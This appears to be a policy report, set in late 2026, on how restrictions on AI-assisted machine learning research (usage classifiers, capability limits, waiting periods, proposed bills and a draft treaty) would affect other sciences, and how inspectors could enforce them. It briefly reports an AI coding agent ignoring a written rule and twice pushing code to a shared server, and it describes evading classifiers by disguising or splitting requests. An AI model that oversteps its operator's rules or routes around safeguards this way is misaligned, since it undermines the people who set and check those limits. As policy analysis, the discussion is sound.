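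In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it blocks about 40% less biology than Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 blocked about as much biology as Fable 5 did after the August update, about 0.15 × 0.6 = 9% of the original biology blocks remain. These still include most biology research tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organisations in biomedical research can apply through a verification programme for access to Mythos, the version without the strong biology safeguards.

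Anthropic's biology safeguards could also affect scientific machine learning. To judge how close Mythos 5 came to the second weapons threshold, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics on two tests. In one, the model had to predict and design the behaviour of RNA sequences, and Anthropic compared it with 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. In the other, it had to predict which altered virus shells would still package their genetic material. So the biologist who trains a small network on protein measurements is using a skill that Anthropic treats as evidence of weapons risk. She could pass the check for LLM development and still lose Fable's help because of the biology classifier.

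### What counts as a false positive

Anthropic says that, as of September 2026, its false positive rates were lowest in biology, distillation and frontier LLM development. The company is confident enough to charge for many of the requests it blocks in these categories, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The claim about biology seems to conflict with its advice that professional biologists should not rely on the model.

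The two statements are consistent because of how Anthropic defines an error. In its account of the biology update, a false positive is a block on content outside the scope of the safeguard. Drug design is inside the scope because it could serve good or bad purposes. When the classifier blocks a chemist who is looking for a cancer drug, it is working as intended, so the block doesn't count as a false positive even though she loses the help.

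Machine learning would raise the same difficulty if a developer widened the restriction from frontier LLMs to the training of any neural network. A classifier could then apply the rule almost perfectly and still block every biologist training a stability predictor. To measure the harm to other sciences, the developer would have to count every legitimate scientific request the system blocks, including those its rules prohibit.

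### How rare mistakes add up

Even a classifier with a tiny error rate can block more legitimate requests than forbidden ones, because forbidden requests are so rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 200 are forbidden machine learning research and 999,800 are legitimate. If the classifier catches 90% of the forbidden requests, it blocks 180 and misses 20. The number of legitimate requests it blocks depends on its false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it flags by mistake.

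| False positive rate | Legitimate requests blocked | Forbidden requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 100 | 180 | 64% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 180 | 15% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 180 | 1.8% |

At 0.1%, the classifier is right about 99.9% of legitimate requests, which sounds excellent, yet most of the people it blocks have done nothing forbidden. In general, if a share p of requests is forbidden, the classifier catches a share r of them and the false positive rate is f, then the share of blocks that are correct is

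pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

When p is very small, f has to be smaller still, or the second term in the denominator swamps the first.

Anthropic estimated that its limit would affect 0.03% of traffic. If traffic means requests, that is 300 in a million, so the false positive rate could not be above about 0.03% even if every affected request were legitimate. If 180 of the 300 were blocked correctly, as in the example, the other 120 would be mistakes, a false positive rate of about 0.012%. Anthropic made the estimate before the reversal, though, and then warned that false positives might rise.

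The overall error rate also doesn't show who gets blocked. A classifier for distributed training will make its errors on requests that resemble distributed training, not on recipes or legal letters. Suppose 2,000 of the million requests are legitimate but look similar to forbidden ones, such as a climate scientist's code for running a large model on many chips, and all 100 mistakes fall on them. Their false positive rate is then 5%. If a project takes 50 such requests and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one block is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. At the overall rate of 0.01%, it would be about 0.5%.

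A developer can wrongly block fewer requests by requiring stronger evidence before it blocks, but it will then miss more forbidden ones. Missing some requests should be more acceptable in machine learning than in biology, where a single one could help somebody make a weapon. A missed request about distributed training only saves an engineer some time, and the limit can still slow AI if it stops most of this help. So a machine learning classifier doesn't need the large safety margin that Anthropic gave its biology classifier.

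### What a narrow target leaves open

Anthropic's limit on LLM development probably does little harm to other sciences, mainly because it covers so little, like the narrow target for a limit on ability. The biologist's stability predictor and the engineer's small-scale test of leaving out near-duplicate text are both very different from the limit's examples. The engineer's requests would read like those of a university student with a similar project, and Anthropic says that the vast majority of AI research should pass.

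The limit might slow research only a little. Suppose, as an invented example, that Fable makes every part of an outside laboratory's research twice as fast, and that Opus makes it 1.5 times as fast. If the limit means that Opus does 10% of the work instead of Fable, the laboratory needs 0.9/2 + 0.1/1.5 = 0.517 of the original time, so its research is still 1.94 times as fast as it would be without AI. If Opus did 60% of the work, the laboratory would need 0.4/2 + 0.6/1.5 = 0.6 of the original time, and its research would be 1.67 times as fast. That is a real slowdown, but a limit that broad would have to include ordinary tasks such as training small networks and analysing experiments, which biologists and physicists do too.

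Engineers can also present forbidden work as something else. Weather models and language models both need software that coordinates thousands of chips, so someone could ask for help with a weather model and then use much of the code to train a language model. They could also split the job into small pieces, because a single question about how to recover from a failed chip reveals little about the project. Anthropic could look for patterns across many requests, and Help Net Security reports that the safeguards in Fable 5.2 do monitor for misuse in this way. But the more a system relies on such patterns, the more likely it is to flag scientists whose requests look similar.

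### A second kind of limit in Fable 5.2

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also limited Fable 5.2's gains during training in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising kernels for AI chips and improving language model architectures. In these areas, the model performs roughly as well as the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic says that related abilities, including long coding tasks, didn't suffer.

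In this report's terms, this is a limit on ability, applied to a far more capable model than those in the experiments on medicine, biology and Python. It is also milder. The researchers in those experiments tried to bring an ability close to zero, whereas Anthropic kept a few skills from rising above the level of an existing model. The result is encouraging for the idea that one field can be limited without harming others, but there is little public evidence to judge it by. The claim that coding ability was preserved comes from Anthropic itself and doesn't cover chemistry or biology.

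The model is still good at physics. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes and quantum gravity. One was a calculation for very small universes that physicists had left unfinished in 2003 because it was too laborious, and the model completed it largely on its own. But theoretical physics of this kind has little to do with kernels, so it was unlikely to be among the first abilities the limits would harm.

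It isn't clear whether Fable 5.2 also keeps the classifier for LLM development. Help Net Security describes blocks for cybersecurity and biology only, and the help page that lists LLM development covers Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic may have replaced the classifier with the limit on ability, or it may use both. For a scientist whose work is close to LLM development, a classifier sends the whole conversation to an older model, while a limit on ability lets her keep using Fable 5.2 for everything except the weakened skills. She is notified when the classifier switches models, but not when a skill is weakened. Since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, the limit also affects vetted partners who use Mythos, and would affect Anthropic's own staff when they use the released model.

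### Other developers

No other large developer appears to have announced a limit on help with machine learning research. In June, after the reversal, Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. But a company could weaken answers without telling anyone. Critics learned of Anthropic's hidden limit only because the company described it on page 13 of a 319-page document.

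If only Anthropic uses its classifier, an engineer whom Fable turns away can easily switch to a competitor's model, and so can a climate scientist whom it blocks by mistake. Competition therefore reduces both the harm to other sciences and the slowdown in machine learning research. If every developer adopted the classifier, the engineer and the climate scientist would both have fewer ways around it.

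## Can a rule forbid the use of AI on AI and leave other sciences alone?

A law could bind every developer, so that an engineer whom one company turned away couldn't simply go to a competitor. It could also leave the models as they are and govern only what people do with them. Companies, lawmakers and researchers have proposed several rules of this kind since September 2026. A biologist may want to use a frontier model, for example to plan the experiments on her virus-binding protein, or to adapt one by training it further on her laboratory's data. Some of the rules would let her use a model but forbid her to adapt it.

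### A waiting period for each new model

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation with five principles. Four concern risk assessments, testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and the overall pace of AI. The fifth would slow the use of AI to improve AI. According to a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a company that trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

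Amodei chose a waiting period because he sees recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other end would be full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks no company should allow. A waiting period doesn't require anyone to find the point where the danger starts. During the wait, the company keeps using its older models, and its staff have time to study the new one.

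The wording barely restricts the biologist. She could use the new model to plan her protein experiments from the first day. She could also have it write the code for her stability predictor, because a small network on a laptop is not a frontier model. The chemist with 5,000 old notebooks could use the new model to help adapt an older open model.

They would first need access to the new model, though, and developers often keep new models to themselves for a while. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post by a software engineer, recounts that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and is now holding back some newer models until its misuse classifiers improve. Until a model is released, only the company's staff and chosen partners can use it for biology.

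The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes an amendment that would close this gap. No company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. His main aim is to make models safer by letting many people discover their faults. The biologist would get each new model about three months before it could work on the next one. But engineers at every rival AI company would get it too, so the ban would have to cover customers as well as the developer. A developer knows what its own staff are working on, but little about its customers beyond what they type.

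Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic. According to Tech Trenches, it exempts alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend), security and other safety work. The Straits Times reports that the wait could get longer over time.

### How much would the wait slow AI?

A company loses less time than the wait lasts, because its older model keeps working. In the invented company from the start of this report, each new model makes research one and a half times as fast as the last. During a 60-day wait, the older model does as much work as the new one would have done in 40 days, so the company loses only 20 days per generation. In general, a company loses W(1 − 1/k) days during a wait of W days, where k is again the speed-up per generation. If k were 3, it would lose 40 days during a 60-day wait. The rule therefore slows a company most when a new model is a big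 improvement.

With a 14-day wait and a k of 1.5, the company loses under five days per generation. Häggström's estimate of twelve weeks for six generations assumes no progress during the wait. If the company keeps working with its older model, it would lose about four weeks over six generations.

More detailed forecasts give similar results. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far surpasses people at most intellectual work, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses use the AI Futures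 Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

That last assumption matters because Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. Suppose a company improved its model by 8% five times in a row. No single step would look significant, but together they would make the model 47% better. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed its waiting period. It would also need to define when training ends, because the waiting period starts then and developers often keep training a model after they start using it.

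Some critics want to go much further than Amodei's proposals. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. He thinks nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Lifland likes the idea of a wait but would make it longer. He would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

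### What Anthropic has asked Congress for

No bill contains the waiting period yet. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay names no sponsor or committee for it. It also notes that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only to prevent an imminent disaster with damage above a billion dollars or over 50 deaths and serious injuries. Such a law would hardly affect biologists or engineers. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying and predicted that it would continue to oppose strong laws.

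Amodei also wants the government to be able to block some models altogether. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, this would apply to models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A block would apply regardless of what people use the model for, so if the government blocked a model because it was too good at AI research, the biologist would lose it too.

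### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 (S. 5493), and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later (H.R. 10538). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. It would affect the biologist much more than a waiting period would.

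According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House bill defines an advanced AI system as one whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The pause would last until that department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. In the meantime, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that its developer had not yet released. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of specialised examples.)

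The biologist could presumably go on using models that were already on the market, and the threshold would not affect her own small networks. A laptop that performs a trillion operations per second would take about 300,000 years to reach 10²⁵. Most of the pretrained models that scientists adopt have fewer than a billion parameters, which makes them far too small as well. The usual estimate for the computing needed to train a language model is

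6 × parameters × tokens of training text,

so a model with a billion parameters would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens to reach the threshold, more than a hundred times as much text as Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 models.

The pause would mainly affect scientists who adapt large general-purpose models, because it depends on the computing used to train the original model, however little the scientist adds. Meta published Llama 3.1 for anyone to download and modify. Its largest version, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the 8-billion-parameter version took about 7 × 10²³. The chemist could fine-tune the small version on her notebooks but not the large one, even if the work took only an afternoon. The same ban would stop a hospital from fine-tuning the large model on its own records to help doctors find rare diseases.

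Very large scientific models would come close to the threshold. The DNA model Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, so its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. A successor trained with five times as much computation would fall under the pause, even though it could only read and write DNA.

Neither The Standard's report nor *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, mentions an exemption for science or medicine, though the bill itself may contain one. The summary does say that the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems. Developers have to modify a model to remove a capability, so the bill must leave some way to get changes approved. But the pause ends only when the agency is ready to work, so for most of the pause there might be nobody to approve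 a medical project.

The permanent ban would also limit the tools scientists could have later. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. Their definition also covers AI that could disempower humanity. The ban would not cover AlphaFold, which beats people at only one task. But a general research assistant as good as a human expert in biology, chemistry and statistics might fall within the ban, even if nobody ever used it on machine learning. The Standard describes a higher bar, AI that surpasses people in most fields. An assistant that only matched human experts might fall outside a ban that used that definition.

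Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, so universities would probably avoid any work that comes close to breaking them. Both bills have gone to committee, but neither has become law. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the sponsors reintroduce them. The Standard reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original backers, wants the Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda.

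### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill aimed more directly at self-improvement. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary that Khanna shared with CNBC in late September, before he introduced the bill. The bill would ban recursively self-improving models, as well as any model that rewrites its own central goals or the controls that contain it and shut it down, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

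The effect of this ban depends on whether the bill covers only full recursive self-improvement or uses the term in the wide sense, which includes the daily work of every AI laboratory. Neither version would stop the biologist from planning her experiments. But the wide version might cover a system like AutoScientists, in which AI agents train models for biomedical tasks, if those agents also improved their own code.

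She would be more likely to notice the licensing rules. The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, so scientists could use only those it approved. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before a release, and might delay models or charge more for them. Stan says the agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, so a university laboratory that trained its own model would probably escape most of these rules.

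### A treaty that restricts people too

All these rules govern AI systems or how people use them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, have drafted a treaty that would also restrict research by people. Its backers want a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training while people keep access to today's safe applications.

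*Article VIII* of the draft lists five kinds of restricted research:

- better methods for creating frontier models
- distributed training, and training methods designed for ordinary computers
- forms of AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international agency, the ISIA, would classify each activity as controlled or banned research. Governments would monitor controlled research and prohibit banned research. They also could not support banned research themselves, for example by funding, teaching or publishing it.

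The first item on the list applies only to frontier models, but the item on training methods has no such limit. The biologist could still train her stability predictor with an existing method. If she found a way to train such networks faster on a laptop, however, the draft would restrict that work as a training method for consumer hardware. The team behind Evo 2 would have a similar problem with any new method for training across thousands of chips. The items on chips would directly restrict physicists and materials scientists, even those with no interest in AI. This proposal goes further than any other here in closing the indirect routes to better AI.

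The draft also covers a mathematician who finds a faster way to multiply matrices. *Article IX* requires each country to set up secure channels for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" that meet the conditions for restricted research. If her method would make frontier models cheaper to train, she might have to report it and leave it unpublished. She could ask the ISIA for a ruling beforehand, because the agency must answer researchers' questions about the boundaries of restricted research and can change them.

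The United States has moved such a boundary before, though civilian users had to wait eight years. The notes to Article VIII mention that it passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and extended it in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry, which meant sharing some restricted data with private companies.

| Rule | What it bars | What a biologist keeps | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed wait | Using a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models, for 60 to 90 days | Every other use of the model, once she has access | Very little |
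| Anthropic's wait | The same use, by Anthropic only, for 14 days | Every other use, once she has access | Almost nothing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | During the pause, training, modifying or fine-tuning models above 10²⁵ operations and deploying unreleased ones; permanently, superintelligence | Released models, her own networks, adaptation of small models | New frontier models, adaptation of large ones, perhaps a future expert-level assistant |
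| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Self-improving models without approval; frontier models without a licence | Licensed models and probably her own networks | Models that fail to get a licence |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Five kinds of research, by people or AI | Existing AI applications and existing training methods | New training methods, and perhaps the freedom to publish some results |

### How would an inspector tell the jobs apart?

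A rule about purpose needs somebody to check it. Suppose an inspector visits an AI company that has promised not to use its new model on machine learning research for 60 days. The company's biology team uses the model every day.

The inspector could start with the company's records, since most companies log who calls a model, when, and for which project, and could read a random sample of the calls. If a share q of the calls broke the rule, the chance of finding at least one violation among n random calls would be 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 300 calls, the inspector would have a 95% chance of catching a company that broke the rule in 1% of calls, but only a 26% chance if it did so in 0.1%. This assumes that the log is complete and that the inspector recognises every violation.

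An inspector can follow how a result is used, while a classifier has only the request and the answer. The biologist's network is used to predict protein stability, while the engineer's test of near-duplicate text is used to decide on the data for the next large training run. The code for the two projects might look alike, but the inspector could see which results went into the next model.

Nothing like this exists for Anthropic's 14 days, at least in public. Tech Trenches points out that the essay doesn't say whether anyone checks the promise, logs which jobs used the new model, or publishes the log. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as capabilities and which as safety. The post's author gives his AI coding agents a file of written rules, but one agent ignored a rule in capital letters and twice sent code to a shared server. He compares the 14 days to such a file, which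 sets out rules but can't enforce them. A company could enforce the rule in software by denying the new model access to the code for training its successor.

Legal penalties would make the records more trustworthy. Anthropic's stock market filing in October mentioned a delay to its next training run, and Tech Trenches believed that something had really changed because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A law could attach similar risk to false entries in a company's log of model use.

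Evaluators inside the company could check what the logs leave out by talking to engineers, reading plans and asking why a supposed biology project needed the training code. Amodei wants the law to require "employee-like access" for them, and reports that Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but thinks the companies have not given full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. To enforce this rule, an evaluator would need to see a company's methods for building better models, which are the work it most wants to keep secret.

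An inspector could use computing patterns to see what kind of work chips are doing without learning any secrets. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, and they exchange results at every step. Ten thousand chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month, and an inspector could estimate that total from the number of chips and their power use. This would work well for a threshold like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, but it wouldn't reveal the subject of the work. A model learning DNA uses chips in much the same way as a model learning English, and a request to plan a protein experiment uses them in the same way as a request to plan a training experiment.

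The AI Futures Project favours capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. Under such a cap, nobody would have to judge each idea, but an inspector would still have to distinguish the chips used for research from those used to serve customers. A company near its cap would have a reason to classify some of its AI research as biology.

Inspectors could monitor people as well as chips. The methods suggested in Article IX include interviewing researchers who once did restricted work or now work in neighbouring fields, tracking the former group's jobs and whereabouts, and placing auditors in projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. This could be feasible because few people know how to build the largest models. The notes to the article cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated that he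 would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large amount of computing. But a machine learning expert who left AI research for biology, as supporters of a ban might hope, would still be monitored, and a group that trained large models of DNA would be a likely candidate for an auditor.

### Projects that serve both

Some projects would be hard to classify even with complete records. Suppose an AI company has its new model write 10,000 difficult problems about proteins, with solutions, and plans to train its next frontier model on them to make it better at biology. The material is all biology, and biologists would benefit. But a model that is better at biology is also more capable, so under Amodei's wording the company couldn't do this until the wait was over. The rule would still allow the use of AI in biology, but it would delay work on making frontier models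 better at it.

Work for another science can also turn out to be useful for AI. AlphaEvolve sped up both Schrödinger's chemistry models and Gemini's training. If a company's chemists used the new model to write a faster kernel during the wait, its engineers could copy the kernel into the training code the same day. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover the model's output as well as the tasks people gave it, and the company would have to track all the code the model wrote.

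The exemption for safety work creates a similar problem. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as research on getting AI to do what people want. It also made chatbots far more useful, and every large developer adopted it. If researchers made a similar discovery with the new model during the wait, their work would be exempt, but the result would improve the next frontier model.

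A regulator could treat every borderline project as machine learning research. If the restriction were only a temporary wait, this would do little harm, because scientists could use the older model in the meantime. If the new model would have made the biologist's whole project one and a half times as fast, a mistaken 90-day wait would delay her by 30 days. In practice the delay would be shorter, because a better model wouldn't make her proteins grow faster. Under a pause with no end date, the same mistake could end her project.

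## What would a ban cost the other sciences?

A biologist who loses 30 days to a mistaken ruling can see what she has lost. A ban on using AI for machine learning research would also cause losses that are harder to see, and the largest could fall on scientists whose requests were never close to what it prohibits.

### Four kinds of loss

Some scientists would lose help by mistake, and a more accurate classifier would make those mistakes rarer. Others would lose it because the rule covered their work. A rule that applied to training any neural network, for example, would cover the biologist's stability predictor, and she could get help with it again only if lawmakers or the company narrowed the rule.

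A limit on ability could also affect scientists who never train a network. If removing machine learning research ability also made a model slightly worse at statistics, a chemist who asked it for error bars would get slightly worse ones. She would have no refusal to report, because the model would still answer her.

A ban would also delay better models. The delay would affect every scientist who uses AI, including a historian of physics who has never written code.

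Limits that block help or reduce a model's ability take away a share of what AI can do for science in a given year. Developers can reduce that share, as Anthropic did when it improved Fable 5's biology classifier. But the loss from a slowdown grows every year, because each year's shortfall adds to the last.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose AI is worth 1 unit to the other sciences this year, and that its value would grow by 50% a year without a ban. Over the next three years it would be worth 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.38, or about 7.1 units in total. If a ban slowed that growth to 20% a year, the total would be 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.73, or about 4.4. The other sciences would lose about 2.7 units from the slowdown alone, not counting any loss from blocked requests.

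If the ban also blocks 12% of the remaining help, 10% because it counts as machine learning and 2% by mistake, that removes 12% of 4.4, or about 0.5. A perfect classifier would avoid only the mistaken blocks, which account for less than 0.1. If the developer also removed some ability in training, making the rest of the help 5% less useful, the sciences would lose another 0.2.

If the ban barely slows AI, the other sciences lose more from blocked help than from the slowdown. With growth of 45% a year instead of 50%, the total is about 6.6, only 0.5 less than without the slowdown. Blocking 12% of the help then removes about another 0.8, mostly because the rule covers scientific machine learning. In this example, the slowdown reduces the total more than the blocking does whenever the ban pushes growth below about 43%.

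Over a longer period, the slowdown matters more than the blocking, even under a mild ban. After ten years, the total would be about 170 with growth of 50% and 129 with growth of 45%. The slowdown would then reduce the total by 41 and the blocking by about 16. Growth of 50% is unlikely to last ten years, but any steady difference in growth rates has this effect. A ban that ended after two years and let AI catch up would reduce the total much less.

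### How far would growth fall?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative judgement that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old one, or 62% of the current pace, which gives a rough idea of how much a ban would slow AI.

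If the value of AI to other sciences grows in proportion to these benchmark scores, a ban that removed all of AI's help with machine learning research would cut growth from 50% to 1.5^0.62 − 1, or about 29% a year. METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The table repeats the calculation for each figure, keeping the 80% share and the invented 12% of blocked help. The last two columns show losses over three years, out of a possible 7.1.

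| Acceleration since October 2025 | Yearly growth under a ban | Lost to the slowdown | Lost to blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 times | 21% | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 1.9 times | 29% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 1.4 times | 37% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.1 times | 46% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The slowdown sets the other sciences back more than the blocking does in every row but the last. However, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a smaller speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

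In Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that its index may exaggerate improvement on messier work because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If either is true, a ban would do less harm than the table shows. But METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, although it has little confidence in that finding. If AI's contribution keeps growing, a ban will do more harm each year than the table shows.

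The table is also based on a complete ban that everyone obeys. Amodei's proposed 60-day wait would delay the invented company by about 20 days per generation. If a generation takes a year, growth falls only from 50% to about 47%, and the sciences lose 0.3 over three years. Almost none of the sciences' requests would be blocked in the meantime.

All of these calculations depend on the assumption that AI's value to science rises as fast as its test scores. Results so far suggest this is close to true in mathematics but much less true in biology.

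### What AI has added so far

The most striking result of 2026 is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician on Anthropic's staff, found with Claude and released on 20 November. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It implies, roughly, that the number of primes below x never differs from a known formula by much more than √x.

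Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics certified the proof a day later. They ran it through several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept a wrong argument. They used an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

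Credit is harder to settle. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he also said he had steered the research towards a promising approach. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, won't consider a prize until at least two years after the proof appears in a suitable publication, and it also requires that mathematicians generally accept the proof.

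Mathematicians don't yet understand the proof either. In Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University explains that reading an ordinary paper gives a mathematician a deep understanding of why something is true. A computer check doesn't, so he still has to work to understand the proof. The result has no immediate practical use, but it confirms many theorems that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the Riemann hypothesis.

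In physics and chemistry, the 2026 results come mostly from companies. Like the proof, Fable 5.2's work on quantum gravity and AlphaEvolve's speed-up of Schrödinger's chemistry models are gains in thinking or calculation that required no new measurements.

Ran Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two AI systems for biology that appeared together in *Nature*. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and experiments and analyses data. Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, does similar work and identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Each did in hours the reading and analysis that would usually take a team weeks or months. FutureHouse says a newer system, Kosmos, does six months of research in a day, but that figure comes from early users' estimates.

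A 2025 study cited in OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) measured AlphaFold's effect more carefully. Scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimentally measured protein structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher than comparable colleagues. Papers linked to AlphaFold were also about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. This is a large effect for a single tool, but far smaller than the praise for it suggests. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has described AlphaFold as a billion years of PhD time done in one.

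OpenAI also reports that about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for graduate-level or professional work in the life sciences. About three-quarters of them use it to find and compare papers, and about a quarter use it to support analysis. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its product as useful to medicine, but these figures suggest scientists still use it mainly for the early stages of research.

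### Why laboratories can't keep up

A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether AI helps beginners do physical laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted the kinds of steps needed to make a virus from its genetic material, such as growing cells. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the main sequence of steps, against 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks.

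The trial is weak evidence about today's scientists, because its participants were novices and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. But unlike most benchmarks, it tests whether good written advice leads to cells that grow.

For professionals, the delays are often outside the laboratory. Blekhman notes that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and many applications fail. Recruiting patients for a study can take years. Mice with the right genes take months to breed, and in some disease models the animals have to grow old before they show anything useful. Ethics committees, biosafety offices and university lawyers add more months.

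By Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up a fraction f of a project's work by a factor of s, the project takes 1 − f + f/s of its original time. Blekhman supposes that reading papers and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project. If AI made that part 100 times as fast, the project would still take 0.95 + 0.0005, or about 95%, of its original time.

He also describes Capable, a start-up in San Francisco that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To reach that speed, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. The laboratory also limited what Robin could do. According to a reader's comment on Blekhman's essay, the scientists replaced some of the materials Robin had proposed with ones that were easier and quicker to get.

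Drugs then face the longest wait, in clinical development. According to OpenAI, this stage takes a median of 8.3 years for innovative drugs, and the whole path from research to approval takes 12 to 15 years. The average length of trials rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018. Only 7.9% of drugs that enter the first phase of trials reach approval. AI-focused companies and their partners had brought 75 molecules into trials by late 2023, but by mid-2025 no drug that AI had discovered or designed had passed the third phase, which is usually the last. According to one analysis that OpenAI cites, AI could shorten clinical development by more than 20%, or over a year and a half.

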